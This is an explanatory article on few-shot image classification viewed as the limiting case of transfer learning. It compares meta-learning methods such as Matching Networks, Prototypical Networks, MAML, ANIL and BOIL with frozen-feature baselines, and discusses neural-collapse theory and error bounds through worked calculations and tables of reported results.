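# Few-shot classification as the limiting case of transfer learning: new classes, few examples and the choice of pretraining

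## What few-shot classification asks of a pretrained model

In few-shot classification, a model must sort images into classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. The problem comes up wherever labelled images are scarce or expensive, as with photographs of rare species, scans of uncommon diseases, or faces of people who appear in only a few pictures.

A modern image network has millions of adjustable weights, and one or five pictures of a class are far too few to set them. Researchers therefore first train the network on a large collection of other images, a step called pretraining, and then give it the small task. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to improve its results on another. Few-shot classification is close to the limiting case of this, because the new task supplies almost no training data.

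### The parts of a few-shot task

A typical image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called the feature vector, and the output layer turns the feature vector into a score for each class. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the backbone has about 23 million weights and turns an image of about 150,000 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) into 2,048 features. The output layer has one row of 2,048 weights for each class, and a class's score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in that row.

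The classes in the pretraining collection are called source classes, or base classes in many papers. A common source is ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The target classes, or novel classes, are those the model must then recognise from a few examples. In the standard setting the two sets are class-disjoint, meaning they share no classes.

An N-way K-shot task has N target classes and K labelled examples of each. Suppose a network has learned from a thousand source classes that don't include coatis, numbats, okapis, tapirs or pangolins. A 5-way 1-shot task on those five animals has a support set of five labelled photographs, one of each animal. The query set might hold 15 more photographs of each, 75 in all. The model has to give each query photograph one of the five names, and random guessing would get 20% right on average.

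One unlucky photograph, such as one of a tapir half behind a tree, can skew the result of such a task, so researchers draw many tasks at random and report the average accuracy. Each task, called an episode, has its own classes, support set and query set. For Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that pools ten image collections, researchers usually draw 600 episodes per collection. Some researchers also pretrain on episodes built from the source classes, which is called episodic training.

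Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, write the prediction for a query image x as g(f(x); S), where f is a backbone whose weights stay fixed across episodes and g is a classifier that depends on the support set S. In principle, S is the only labelled information about the target classes that the model may use. The query labels are used only to score the predictions.

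A simple and common choice for g is the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the support features of each class into a centroid and assigns a query image to the class whose centroid is closest. In a 1-shot task, the centroid is the feature vector of the single example. The features are called frozen if the weights of f stay fixed for the target task. Fine-tuning trains some or all of the backbone further on the support set.

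### The limiting case of transfer learning

Ordinary transfer depends much less on the pretrained model than few-shot classification does. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (Dumoulin et al., 2021) describes the typical target task as having thousands of labelled images or more. For example, a wildlife survey might have 20,000 labelled photographs of forty species, fifteen of which are also source classes. The output layer already has a row of weights that works tolerably well for each of those fifteen. If the features are poor for, say, photographs taken at night, 20,000 images are enough to correct them by further training.

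Suppose the target task still has 20,000 images but no longer shares labels with the source task. The old output layer then has no row for any of the new classes, and the usual remedy is to "chop off" that layer, as Murphy (2021) puts it in *Learning with fewer labeled examples*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook. A new layer with one row per target class is trained on the target images, while the backbone stays frozen or changes slowly. In Murphy's example, a network that learned the ImageNet classes must then grade eye disease. Losing the shared labels does little harm here because the target images can make up for what those labels supplied.

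Having little data is also manageable when some labels are shared with pretraining. The survey might have only five photographs of each species, but the classifier would still have its pretrained weights for the fifteen familiar ones.

In few-shot classification, the classes are new and the examples are few. The pretrained network's output layer has a row of weights for a class it was trained on, such as "bee", but none for a new class, such as "coati". A 5-way task needs 5 × 2,048 = 10,240 new output weights, and in the 1-shot case there are only five photographs to set them with. Many different settings fit those five photographs perfectly but classify new photographs differently. Retraining the backbone's 23 million weights on the same five photographs carries an even greater risk of overfitting. This is why a rule as simple as nearest centroid, which has no weights to fit, does well in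 this setting.

Classification then depends almost entirely on the backbone f. If f places photographs of coatis close together and away from photographs of numbats, one example is enough to name the cluster, but if f mixes the two animals up, five examples will not separate them. The survey *Transfer Metric Learning* (2018) accordingly classes one-shot learning as an extreme case of transfer learning. Some researchers fine-tune on the support set and get better results, but this can correct f only modestly.

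Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested how well a frozen backbone can separate new classes. They took a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and chose 1,000 further classes from a larger version of ImageNet. For every pair of new classes, they ran a nearest-centroid classifier on the frozen features. Its accuracy was 98.6% with five examples per class and 92.0% with one, where guessing gives 50%. With five examples, the same classifier reached about 56% on the features of an untrained ResNet-50, below the 66% it reached on raw pixels. More elaborate classifiers did no better than the nearest centroid.

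The comparison isolates the effect of pretraining because the support images and the rule were the same throughout. The high figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, since two classes are easier than five, most random pairs of classes look very different, and the new photographs came from the same collection as the old ones. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), which covers vision, audio and language models, likewise reports near-chance nearest-centroid accuracy on random representations.

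Galan-Cuenca and colleagues compared pretraining on other classes from the same dataset with training on the support set alone. Across eight datasets and three few-shot architectures, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

### Why a few examples differ from many

A backbone that works well enough with a thousand examples may work poorly with one, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the backbone produces 64 features, and within each of two classes the features follow a Gaussian distribution around the class mean, with variance 1 in every dimension. The two class means are 4 apart. We can rotate the axes so that the means differ in only one dimension, and the other 63 then carry no information about the class.

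If the classifier has the true means, the boundary lies halfway between them, 2 units from each. A query image falls on the wrong side when it lies more than 2 standard deviations toward the other mean along the useful dimension, which happens 2.3% of the time. The 63 other dimensions make no difference, because the two means are equal on all of them.

With K examples per class the classifier has only estimates. Each estimated centroid is off from the true mean by a random error with variance 1/K in every one of the 64 dimensions. Take a query image from class A, and compute its squared distance to B's centroid minus its squared distance to A's centroid, divided by two. The classifier is right when this score is positive. The average score is 4²/2 = 8 whatever K is, because both centroids are equally noisy and the noise cancels on average. The variance of the score, with d for the number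 of dimensions, is

16(1 + 1/K) + 2d/K + d/K²

The term 16(1 + 1/K) comes from the query's scatter and the error in B's centroid, both along the line between the two means. The term 2d/K comes from chance alignments between the query's scatter and the errors of the two centroids, summed over all 64 dimensions. The term d/K² arises because one centroid's error may be longer than the other's. The score is a sum of many small independent parts, so it is roughly normal, and the probability of misclassifying the query is about the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −8/√variance.

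| Examples per class | 16(1 + 1/K) | 2d/K + d/K² | 8 ÷ standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 192.0 | 0.53 | 30% |
| 5 | 19.2 | 28.2 | 1.16 | 12% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 1.66 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 1.99 | 2.3% |
| True means | 16.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.3% |

The 63 useless dimensions account for nearly all of the third column. If the backbone had produced only the one useful feature, a single example per class would give an error of about 5%. The useless dimensions therefore add about 25 percentage points of error with one example per class and less than a tenth of a point with a thousand. An engineer who tests a backbone only with plentiful target data would not notice how much variation unrelated to the class raises the error when examples are few.

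With one example per class, the squared distance between the two estimated centroids averages 16 + 128 = 144. Only 16 of that comes from the real difference between the classes, so the classifier is mostly comparing noise.

The problem is worse in fine-grained tasks, where the classes resemble one another, such as breeds of dog, and so have means that are closer together. If the means are 2 apart instead of 4, the error is 16% with the true means, 36% with five examples and 44% with one, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

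Unlike the features in the example, real features have unequal variances, which also differ from class to class. Sorscher and colleagues derived a more general error formula that depends on how far apart the class centres are relative to the spread, how the two classes differ in size, how many dimensions the spread covers, and how much of it lies along the line between the centres. They conclude that few-shot learning is easier when the classes vary in more dimensions, which seems to contradict the calculation above. Both results are correct, because Sorscher and colleagues hold the total variation fixed and spread it over more dimensions, whereas each added dimension in the example brings its own unit of variance.

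Their formula also has a short form that leaves out several terms. Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* works through the conditions for dropping them, one of which is that the two classes vary in largely unrelated directions. The example doesn't meet this condition because both classes vary over the same 64 dimensions, and the short form would put the 1-shot error at 21% instead of 30%.

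The same effect appears outside image classification. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) studied models that infer hidden states from recordings of neurons. They generated artificial data from a known process with 4 states and trained 400 models, with between 4 and 15 states, to reproduce it. All the models predicted well with the full data. Dabholkar and Barak then had each model learn to predict a new set of neurons from only six trials. Among the models that had been near the top on the full data, those with superfluous internal structure now did worse. They attribute this to the same few observations being spread over more states.

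### Three gaps between source and target

"New classes" can mean three things, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from mixing them up. The labels can be disjoint, meaning that no target class is on the list of source classes. The classes can be semantically distant, or far apart in meaning, which researchers usually measure on WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. There can also be domain shift, a difference in the kind of image, whatever the classes. Labels are either disjoint or not, depending on how someone drew up the lists, while semantic distance and domain shift vary by degree.

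| Source → target | Labels disjoint? | Semantic distance | Domain shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of some bird species → photographs of other bird species | Yes | Small | Almost none |
| Photographs of birds → photographs of boats | Yes | Large | Small |
| Photographs of birds → sketches of the same species | No | None | Large |
| Photographs of everyday objects → X-rays labelled by diagnosis | Yes | Large | Large |

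The case with the sketches is domain adaptation, not few-shot classification in the standard sense. Murphy calls domain adaptation the "dual" of transfer learning because the inputs change and the labels stay the same.

Standard benchmarks mostly belong in the top row. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues point to Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Its source and target sets contain different characters, but every image is black-and-white handwriting. In miniImageNet, which has 100 classes of colour photographs, they list similar classes such as house finch and robin, meerkat and ferret, and catamaran and yawl. Although the classes have different names, a network that has learned one class in such a pair can learn the other more easily.

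Two different datasets may still share classes or contain similar images. miniImageNet and tieredImageNet both come from ImageNet, so their classes may overlap, and even where they do not, the photographs are of the same sort. Some papers have nonetheless treated them as separate sources.

At the other extreme, *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) studies transfer between a source and target that share neither classes nor kind of image, and gives the learner unlabelled target images to compensate. This problem is realistic, but when accuracy drops, it is unclear whether the new classes or the new kind of image caused it.

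Domain shift and semantic distance are also hard to separate formally. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues define domain shift as a difference between the distributions of source and target images. That distribution changes a little whenever the classes change, since photographs of boats contain more sea than photographs of birds. They describe the distributions as approximately equal for classes from one dataset, which requires a judgement about how much difference matters. To measure semantic distance, an experiment has to keep the kind of image constant, for example by taking all its classes from one collection of photographs.

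### Is it transfer learning at all?

Surveys disagree about whether few-shot learning is a form of transfer learning. Yao's doctoral report, *Machine learning with limited data* (2021), calls the current form of few-shot classification a special case of transfer learning, since knowledge passes from a source dataset to a target dataset. *A Comprehensive Survey of Few-shot Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says few-shot learning can be transfer learning, but only if the prior knowledge comes from pretraining on other tasks or domains. The survey also covers methods that enlarge the small dataset with altered copies of its own images, which require no source classes.

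By contrast, *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (Zhang and Gao, 2019) places few-shot learning among methods that are "similar but essentially different" from its subject. It sorts problems by how the source and target categories overlap, and covers cases where the two sets are identical or one contains the other, but not cases where they are disjoint. Yet the survey describes zero-shot learning, where the categories also don't overlap, as a special case of transfer learning.

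This disagreement is mostly about terminology. "Few-shot" means that labelled data is scarce, and "transfer" means that the model uses what it learned from other data. A network that learns from the support set alone is doing few-shot learning without transfer. Pretraining on source classes and testing on disjoint target classes is transfer learning by any ordinary definition, and the limiting-case argument applies to it.

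Dumoulin and colleagues treat transfer learning and meta-learning (training a model to learn new tasks) as two families, though they note in a footnote that meta-learning could also count as a form of transfer. The separation between the two communities had made their results impossible to compare directly, because they had been using different benchmarks, image sizes and network sizes.

Two related problems have similar names. In zero-shot learning, the model gets no labelled examples of the target classes and must rely on descriptions or attributes of those classes. Many people also use "few-shot learning" to mean prompting a language model with examples, which puts the examples in the model's input text and leaves its weights unchanged. In that setting, there is usually no list of source classes that the new classes could be disjoint from.

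Researchers have three main explanations of what a pretrained model transfers to new classes. Some think it transfers a learning procedure, because training on many small tasks makes a network good at small tasks in general. Others think it transfers general features that are good enough for almost any simple classifier to work on top of them. A more sceptical view is that few-shot accuracy comes mostly from similarity between the training and target data, so accuracy on a benchmark depends heavily on how closely its source classes resemble its target classes.

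## The view that a learning procedure is what transfers

Ordinary pretraining differs from a few-shot task because it teaches a network to sort images into a fixed list of classes, with hundreds of examples of each. Supporters of meta-learning argue that a model should train on the task it will later perform. The rule that "test and train conditions must match" comes from *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016).

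The argument is by analogy with ordinary learning. A network trained on many photographs of bees can recognise a bee in a new photograph, so a network trained on many small classification tasks should be able to handle a new small task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, accordingly treat whole tasks as training examples. The learned procedure should then work for any classes.

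### Episodic training

Take miniImageNet, with 64 of its 100 classes as source classes and 600 images of each, and suppose the target tasks will be 5-way 1-shot. Episodic training repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw five source classes at random and number them 1 to 5 in arbitrary order.
2. Draw one image of each class for the support set and 15 others of each for the query set.
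3. Have the model label the 75 query images, using the support set as its only guide to what the five numbers mean.
4. Compute the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct classes a low probability.
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then discard the episode and draw another.

A class may be labelled 2 in one episode and 5 in the next, so the network cannot reduce the loss by memorising which label goes with which kind of image and has to use the support set instead. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose five classes out of 64, but all of these tasks reuse the same 64 classes.

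The strict form of the rule requires training episodes to have the same N and K as the test tasks. *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training*, a 2025 paper, still states it that way.

### Three ways to learn from a support set

Episodic training leaves open how the model uses the support set in step 3. Matching Networks compare the query image with every support image and let the most similar ones count most. The probability that query x belongs to class c is the sum of the weights a(x, xᵢ) over the support images xᵢ of class c, where

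a(x, xᵢ) = exp(cos(f(x), g(xᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), g(xⱼ)))

Here f and g are backbones, which may be the same network, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. This weighting is a simple form of attention, a mechanism that combines stored items in proportion to their relevance. Suppose a query photograph has similarities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the support photographs of a coati, a numbat, an okapi, a tapir and a pangolin. The exponentials are 2.46, 1.65, 1.35, 1.22 and 1.11, which add up to about 7.78, so the model gives "coati" a probability of 32% and "numbat" 21%. New classes require no change to the weights of f and g. In a more elaborate version, called full context embeddings, the features of each image also depend on the rest of the support set, so the network can encode two similar support images differently.

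Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built the nearest-centroid classifier into training. With μ_c for the centroid of class c, the probability that query x belongs to that class is

P(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − μⱼ‖²)

The negative squared distance expands to −‖f(x)‖² + 2μ_c·f(x) − ‖μ_c‖². The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels out. The other two terms form an ordinary output layer in which class c has the weight row 2μ_c and the bias −‖μ_c‖². A Prototypical Network therefore computes the missing row for a new class from its support images. With one example per class, the method is identical to Matching Networks that use the same distance.

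The choice of distance greatly affected accuracy. Snell and colleagues reached 68.2% on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with squared Euclidean distance, but 51.5% with cosine distance.

Finn and colleagues' method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), changes the network itself for each task. It looks for initial weights θ from which a few steps of ordinary training on the support set are enough. For each task i in a batch, an inner loop takes one or more gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss:

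θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; support set of task i)

An outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ′ on the query images and uses it to improve the starting point:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; query set of task i)

The step sizes α and β set how far the weights move at each update. Because the query loss is computed after adaptation, training on it can lead to a very different starting point from ordinary training on the same tasks. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, task A has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has the loss 4.5(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. With α = 0.1, one step moves θ a tenth of the way to its best value in task A and nine tenths of the way in task B.

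| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.9, the best for the two tasks together without adaptation | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| θ = 0.1, the MAML solution | 3.65 | 0.04 |

MAML's starting point is close to the best value for task A because learning is slow on that task, while a single step nearly solves task B from any starting point.

Finn and colleagues demonstrated the difference on sine waves, where each task was to learn a wave of unknown amplitude and phase from a few points. A network pretrained on all the waves together had been trained on contradictory outputs for the same input, and it failed to adapt to a new wave. The MAML network adapted from five points. Even when the points all lay in one half of the input range, it inferred the shape of the wave in the other half. This is strong evidence that MAML learned a procedure, because no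 fixed function fits all the waves and the network must learn each one from its examples.

On miniImageNet, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy with 1 shot and 63.1% with 5 shots. The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so it involves second derivatives. A version that omits them needs less computation and did about as well, at 48.1% and 63.2%.

### Matching Networks against an ordinary classifier

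Vinyals and colleagues tested this view by comparing Matching Networks with an ordinary classifier. On Omniglot, they trained on 1,200 characters and tested on the other 423, adding rotated copies of the images. The baseline was a small convolutional network trained to classify the source characters. At test time, they removed its output layer and gave each query image the label of the support image with the most similar features. They also tried fine-tuning the baseline on the support set. For the second test, they created miniImageNet, trained on 80 of its classes and tested on 20 others.

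| Task | Raw pixels | Baseline classifier | Baseline, best fine-tuned result | Matching Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 41.7% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 63.2% | 95.0% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 26.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 42.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 23.0% | 36.6% | 38.4% | 41.2% |
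| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 26.6% | 46.0% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

The Matching Networks column is for the simple version without fine-tuning. With full context embeddings and fine-tuning, the miniImageNet figures rose to 46.6% and 60.0%.

On Omniglot the advantage was largest when examples were fewest, as the view implies, but on miniImageNet it was larger with five examples than with one. Matching Networks also differed from the baseline in two ways, either of which could explain the gap. They trained on episodes, and they trained directly for the feature comparison used at test time, while the baseline learned features for an output layer that was discarded at test time. Later studies found ordinary pretraining a much stronger competitor than it appears here.

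### Do training and test conditions have to match?

Snell and colleagues varied the training episodes and found that matching the number of examples per class to the test usually helped, but matching the number of classes did not. On 5-shot tests, 20-way training with five examples per class gave 68.2% accuracy, against 65.0% with one example per class. On 5-way 1-shot tests, training on 5-way episodes gave 46.1% and training on 30-way episodes gave 49.4%. Snell and colleagues suggest that harder episodes force the network to make finer distinctions.

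*On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (Laenen and Bertinetto, 2020) drops episodes altogether and trains with Neighbourhood Component Analysis, an older loss that compares every image in a batch with every other and makes no distinction between support and query. An episode compares query images only with support images, which leaves most of the possible comparisons unused. With 20 classes, five support images and 15 query images per class, a batch of 400 images contains 3,800 pairs from the same class and 76,000 pairs from different classes. The episode uses 1,500 of the same-class pairs and 28,500 of the others.

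With the same kind of backbone and a nearest-centroid classifier at test time, this non-episodic training beat their best-tuned Prototypical Networks on three datasets, by 1.2 to 2.1 points in the 1-shot case and 0.5 to 1.0 points in the 5-shot case. When they discarded pairs at random, accuracy fell to roughly the level of episodic methods that used the same number of pairs, so for these methods training on episodes had about the same effect as discarding part of the training data. Zhang (2024), in *Episodic-free Task Selection for Few-shot Learning*, also reports that episodic training often does worse than non-episodic training.

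The result undermines the matching rule for methods that only compare features. The question remains open for MAML, which trains the network to adapt to the support set.

### What the view predicts for distant classes

If a learning procedure is what transfers, the target classes themselves should matter little. A procedure that can distinguish five kinds of bird using one photograph of each should also work on five kinds of boat. Its success should depend mainly on whether the new tasks are structured like the training tasks, for example in how similar the classes within a task are to one another.

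Vinyals and colleagues warn that the model "will not work" once the test tasks diverge far from the training tasks, but they give no measure of how far is too far. They also tested a network trained on Omniglot characters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In 10-way 1-shot tasks it reached 72% accuracy, against about 63% for the baseline classifier. This 9-point lead is well below the 18 to 24 points in the 1-shot Omniglot tests, although both datasets consist of handwriting. On ImageNet, the lead vanished when every target class was a breed of dog. They attribute this to training episodes made of randomly mixed classes.

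As a remedy for the dogs, they proposed training on episodes of similar classes. That follows from the view, but it requires knowing in advance what kind of task is coming.

### Rapid learning or feature reuse

The first serious challenge to the view came from a study of MAML, itself a meta-learning method. MAML may succeed because its starting weights allow the whole network to change quickly for each task, or because they already produce features so good that the network barely needs to change. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested which happens.

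They separated the output layer from the backbone. The output layer has to change in every task because its five outputs stand for different classes each time, so they had to look to the backbone for an answer. They trained a small network of four convolutional layers with MAML on miniImageNet, then froze some or all of those layers at test time.

| Layers kept fixed at test time | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
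|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Layer 1 | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| Layers 1–2 | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| Layers 1–3 | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing the entire backbone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one example per class and by about 2 points with five. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the convolutional layers' activity before and after adaptation scored above 0.9, and the output layer's scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

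They then removed the inner loop from the backbone during training as well, so that only the output layer adapted to each task. This method, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), reached 46.7% accuracy on 1-shot miniImageNet and 61.5% on 5-shot, and it did better than MAML on Omniglot. Finally, they deleted the output layer of an ANIL-trained network and classified query images by their cosine similarity to the support images, as in Matching Networks. Without any adaptation, accuracy was 48.0% for 1-shot and 62.2% for 5-shot.

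So on these benchmarks the learned procedure did little at test time, and a fixed comparison of frozen features could replace it. Finn and colleagues had noted in 2017 that changing mainly the top layer might be enough if the features suit many tasks. The finding remains the standard account of MAML on such benchmarks, and the 2026 survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* repeats it.

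### What defenders can answer

One reply is that episodes may still be the best way to obtain good features, even if the procedure does little at test time. Raghu and colleagues provide evidence for this by training the same small network in several ways and applying the same cosine rule to the frozen features each time.

| How the backbone was obtained | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
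| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all source classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Random weights, no training | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All tasks together, with no adaptation to each | 26.5% | 34.2% |

Training on episodes beats ordinary classification training by 7 to 9 points. This supports episodic training but not the original claim that a learning procedure transfers, because the features are transferred instead. The result also comes from only one very small network.

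Another reply is that feature reuse reflects the choice of benchmarks. In Omniglot and miniImageNet, the main datasets in the feature-reuse study, source and target classes are so alike that features suited to one set will usually suit the other. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, constructed artificial regression tasks in which the early layers had to differ from task to task while the last layer could stay nearly the same. They measured how much MAML changed the features on a scale from 0 to 1, on which miniImageNet had scored 0.10. The score was above 0.12 on all of more than sixteen artificial benchmarks, and it reached 0.44 when the supply of tasks was unlimited. The network overfitted when it had only 200 distinct tasks, but not when the supply was unlimited. This is relevant to miniImageNet, where millions of episodes come from a few dozen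 classes. The experiment shows that MAML can change its features when the tasks require it, but not that classifying photographs is such a task. Taking more adaptation steps at test time neither changed the features further nor improved the results.

Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, changed the algorithm rather than the benchmarks. Their method reverses ANIL by fixing the output layer in the inner loop and adapting only the backbone, so the features have to change. They expected this to help most when source and target differ, because reused features become less useful as the two become less similar.

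| Source → target, 5-way 1-shot | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → miniImageNet | 47.4% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars → cars | 45.3% | 46.8% | 56.8% |
| miniImageNet → birds | 40.5% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Cars → miniImageNet | 27.0% | 28.7% | 33.7% |
| Birds → cars | 32.2% | 33.1% | 35.4% |

BOIL was ahead in all five cases, but its largest gain was from cars to other cars, where the domain does not change. Changing the features therefore seems to help with fine-grained tasks at least as much as with distant ones. The figures also somewhat overstate BOIL's advantage, since Oh and colleagues say their settings suited it better than MAML. Every method did poorly where source and target differed most, and an accuracy of 33.7% is not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

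In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared MAML with ordinary pretraining on 21 benchmarks. MAML did better on the more varied datasets, by a margin they call small.

Newer work keeps the learned procedure but moves it out of the backbone. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (Fifty, Duan and colleagues, 2023) freezes a pretrained backbone and trains a second model to read the labelled support features together with the query and predict the missing label, much as a language model learns from examples in its prompt. In 8 of 11 cases, it matched or beat a leading method that had trained on the test benchmarks, without training on them itself. In this design, the features come from ordinary large-scale pretraining, and the procedure that transfers is the classifier on top of them.

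## The view that the features are what transfer

Raghu and colleagues froze a MAML backbone at test time and lost almost no accuracy. If accuracy depends almost entirely on the features, a researcher can drop the episodes, train an ordinary classifier on all the source classes and reuse its backbone. Supporters of the view expect this approach to match episodic training when both use the same network and data and are tuned equally carefully.

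### The frozen-feature baseline

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, call the method Baseline. It has two stages:

1. Train the backbone and an output layer together to sort images into all the source classes at once.
2. Discard the output layer, freeze the backbone and train a new output layer on the support set.

Chen and colleagues call the second stage fine-tuning, although the backbone does not change. This stage takes only 100 small updates. Other researchers also keep the features frozen but replace the new output layer with a nearest-centroid rule, logistic regression or ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large weights).

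The main argument for this kind of training is that it gives the backbone a harder problem than an episode does. On miniImageNet, an ordinary classifier has to distinguish a boat from the 63 other source classes, while a 5-way episode only requires distinguishing it from four, which are chosen at random and usually look nothing like a boat. A blue background may be enough to identify the boat in the episode, but not when the alternatives include other things photographed against sea or sky.

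Training on many classes should also teach the backbone to ignore pose, lighting and background, because these vary within every class. They vary in the same way within new classes, so a backbone that produces much the same features for a robin in sun and in shade will probably do the same for a bird species that was not in its training data.

Ordinary training also has the practical advantage that no one needs to know in advance how many classes or examples the target tasks will have.

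Chen and colleagues also tested Baseline++, a variant whose output layer scores each class by the cosine similarity between the image's features and that class's weight vector. The length of the feature vector does not affect this score, so the network can reduce its loss only by making the features of images in the same class point in the same direction. This reduces variation within classes, and the weight vectors come to resemble the centroids in a Prototypical Network.

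### Why features for old classes separate new ones

Neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues observed and named in 2020, suggests one possible explanation for why a network trained only to separate the source classes should also separate others. Late in the training of a deep classifier, the features of all training images in a class concentrate around the class mean. The class means spread out until they are equally far apart, and the output layer comes to make the same decisions as a nearest-centroid classifier.

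Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that this clustering extends to classes the network has never seen. They measure it with the class-distance normalised variance, which compares the scatter within two classes with the distance between them:

V(A, B) = (Var(A) + Var(B)) / (2‖μ_A − μ_B‖²)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the mean feature vectors of classes A and B, and Var is the average squared distance of a class's feature vectors from their mean. In the earlier example with 64 features and means 4 apart, each class has a variance of 64, so V = 128/32 = 4. If the backbone produced only the one useful feature, V would be 2/32 = 0.0625.

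A small V guarantees a small few-shot error. Let D be the distance between the mean of the correct class and the mean of a rival. Suppose three distances are all below D/4: from the query image to its own class mean, from that mean to the centroid estimated from the support set, and from the rival's mean to its estimated centroid. Then the query lies within D/2 of its own centroid and more than D/2 from the rival's, so the classifier is right.

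An error therefore requires at least one of the three distances to reach D/4. The probability that a random vector lies that far from its mean is at most 16 times its variance divided by D². The average of K examples has 1/K the variance of a single image. Adding the three probabilities and averaging over the two classes gives an error of at most 16V(1 + 2/K).

Galanti and colleagues prove a somewhat tighter result. For an N-way K-shot task and a nearest-centroid classifier,

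expected error ≤ 16(N − 1)(1/s + 1/K) · V̄

where V̄ is the average of V over all pairs of target classes. In general s equals 1. If every class scatters equally in all directions, s equals the number of features, which makes the bound much smaller. The table gives the bound for 5-way tasks at two values of V̄, assuming a backbone with 256 features. Random guessing has an error of 80%.

| V̄ | 1-shot, any scatter | 5-shot, any scatter | 1-shot, equal scatter | 5-shot, equal scatter |
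|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 128% (no guarantee) | 77% | 64% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 13% | 8% | 6% | 1.3% |

The bound is proportional to the variance V̄, so reducing V̄ tenfold reduces the bound tenfold. The number of examples has less influence in the general case. Going from one example to five reduces the bound by only 40%, and even unlimited examples would only halve its 1-shot value.

### From source classes to target classes

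The bound depends on how the target classes cluster, which nobody can measure during pretraining. Galanti and colleagues connect this clustering to the source classes in two steps. If V is small on the training images, it should also be small on new images of the same classes, and the possible gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of images per class. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) derives the same rate for the variance within a class, again only for classes in the training set.

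The other step treats each class as a single data point. If the source classes are a random sample from some large population of classes, a backbone that clusters them well on average should also cluster other classes from that population. In this step, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of source classes.

The whole argument relies on these assumptions:

- The source classes and the target classes are independent random draws from the same population of classes.
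- There are many source classes, with many images of each.
- The network has reached a low V on its source classes, and its weights are not too large.
- The backbone keeps the means of different classes apart. V grows without limit as two means approach each other.
- The target classes are equally common in the task.
- For the equal-scatter columns in the table, each class must vary by the same amount in every direction, which real features do not.

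The assumption of a common population matters most for few-shot classification. Suppose we draw 64 source classes and 20 different target classes at random from the 100 classes of miniImageNet. Both sets are random samples of the same population, so the assumption is reasonable even though they share no labels. If the source classes are all animals and the target classes are all vehicles, the source set is no longer a random sample of any population that includes the vehicles, and the theory gives no reason to expect the features to work, though they still may.

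So the theory explains transfer to classes with new names and leaves open what happens when the classes are also distant in meaning.

### Tests and later versions of the theory

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen source classes and measured V throughout. With more source classes, V was larger on the source classes because they were harder to separate, but V on the target classes fell and few-shot accuracy rose, as the theory predicts.

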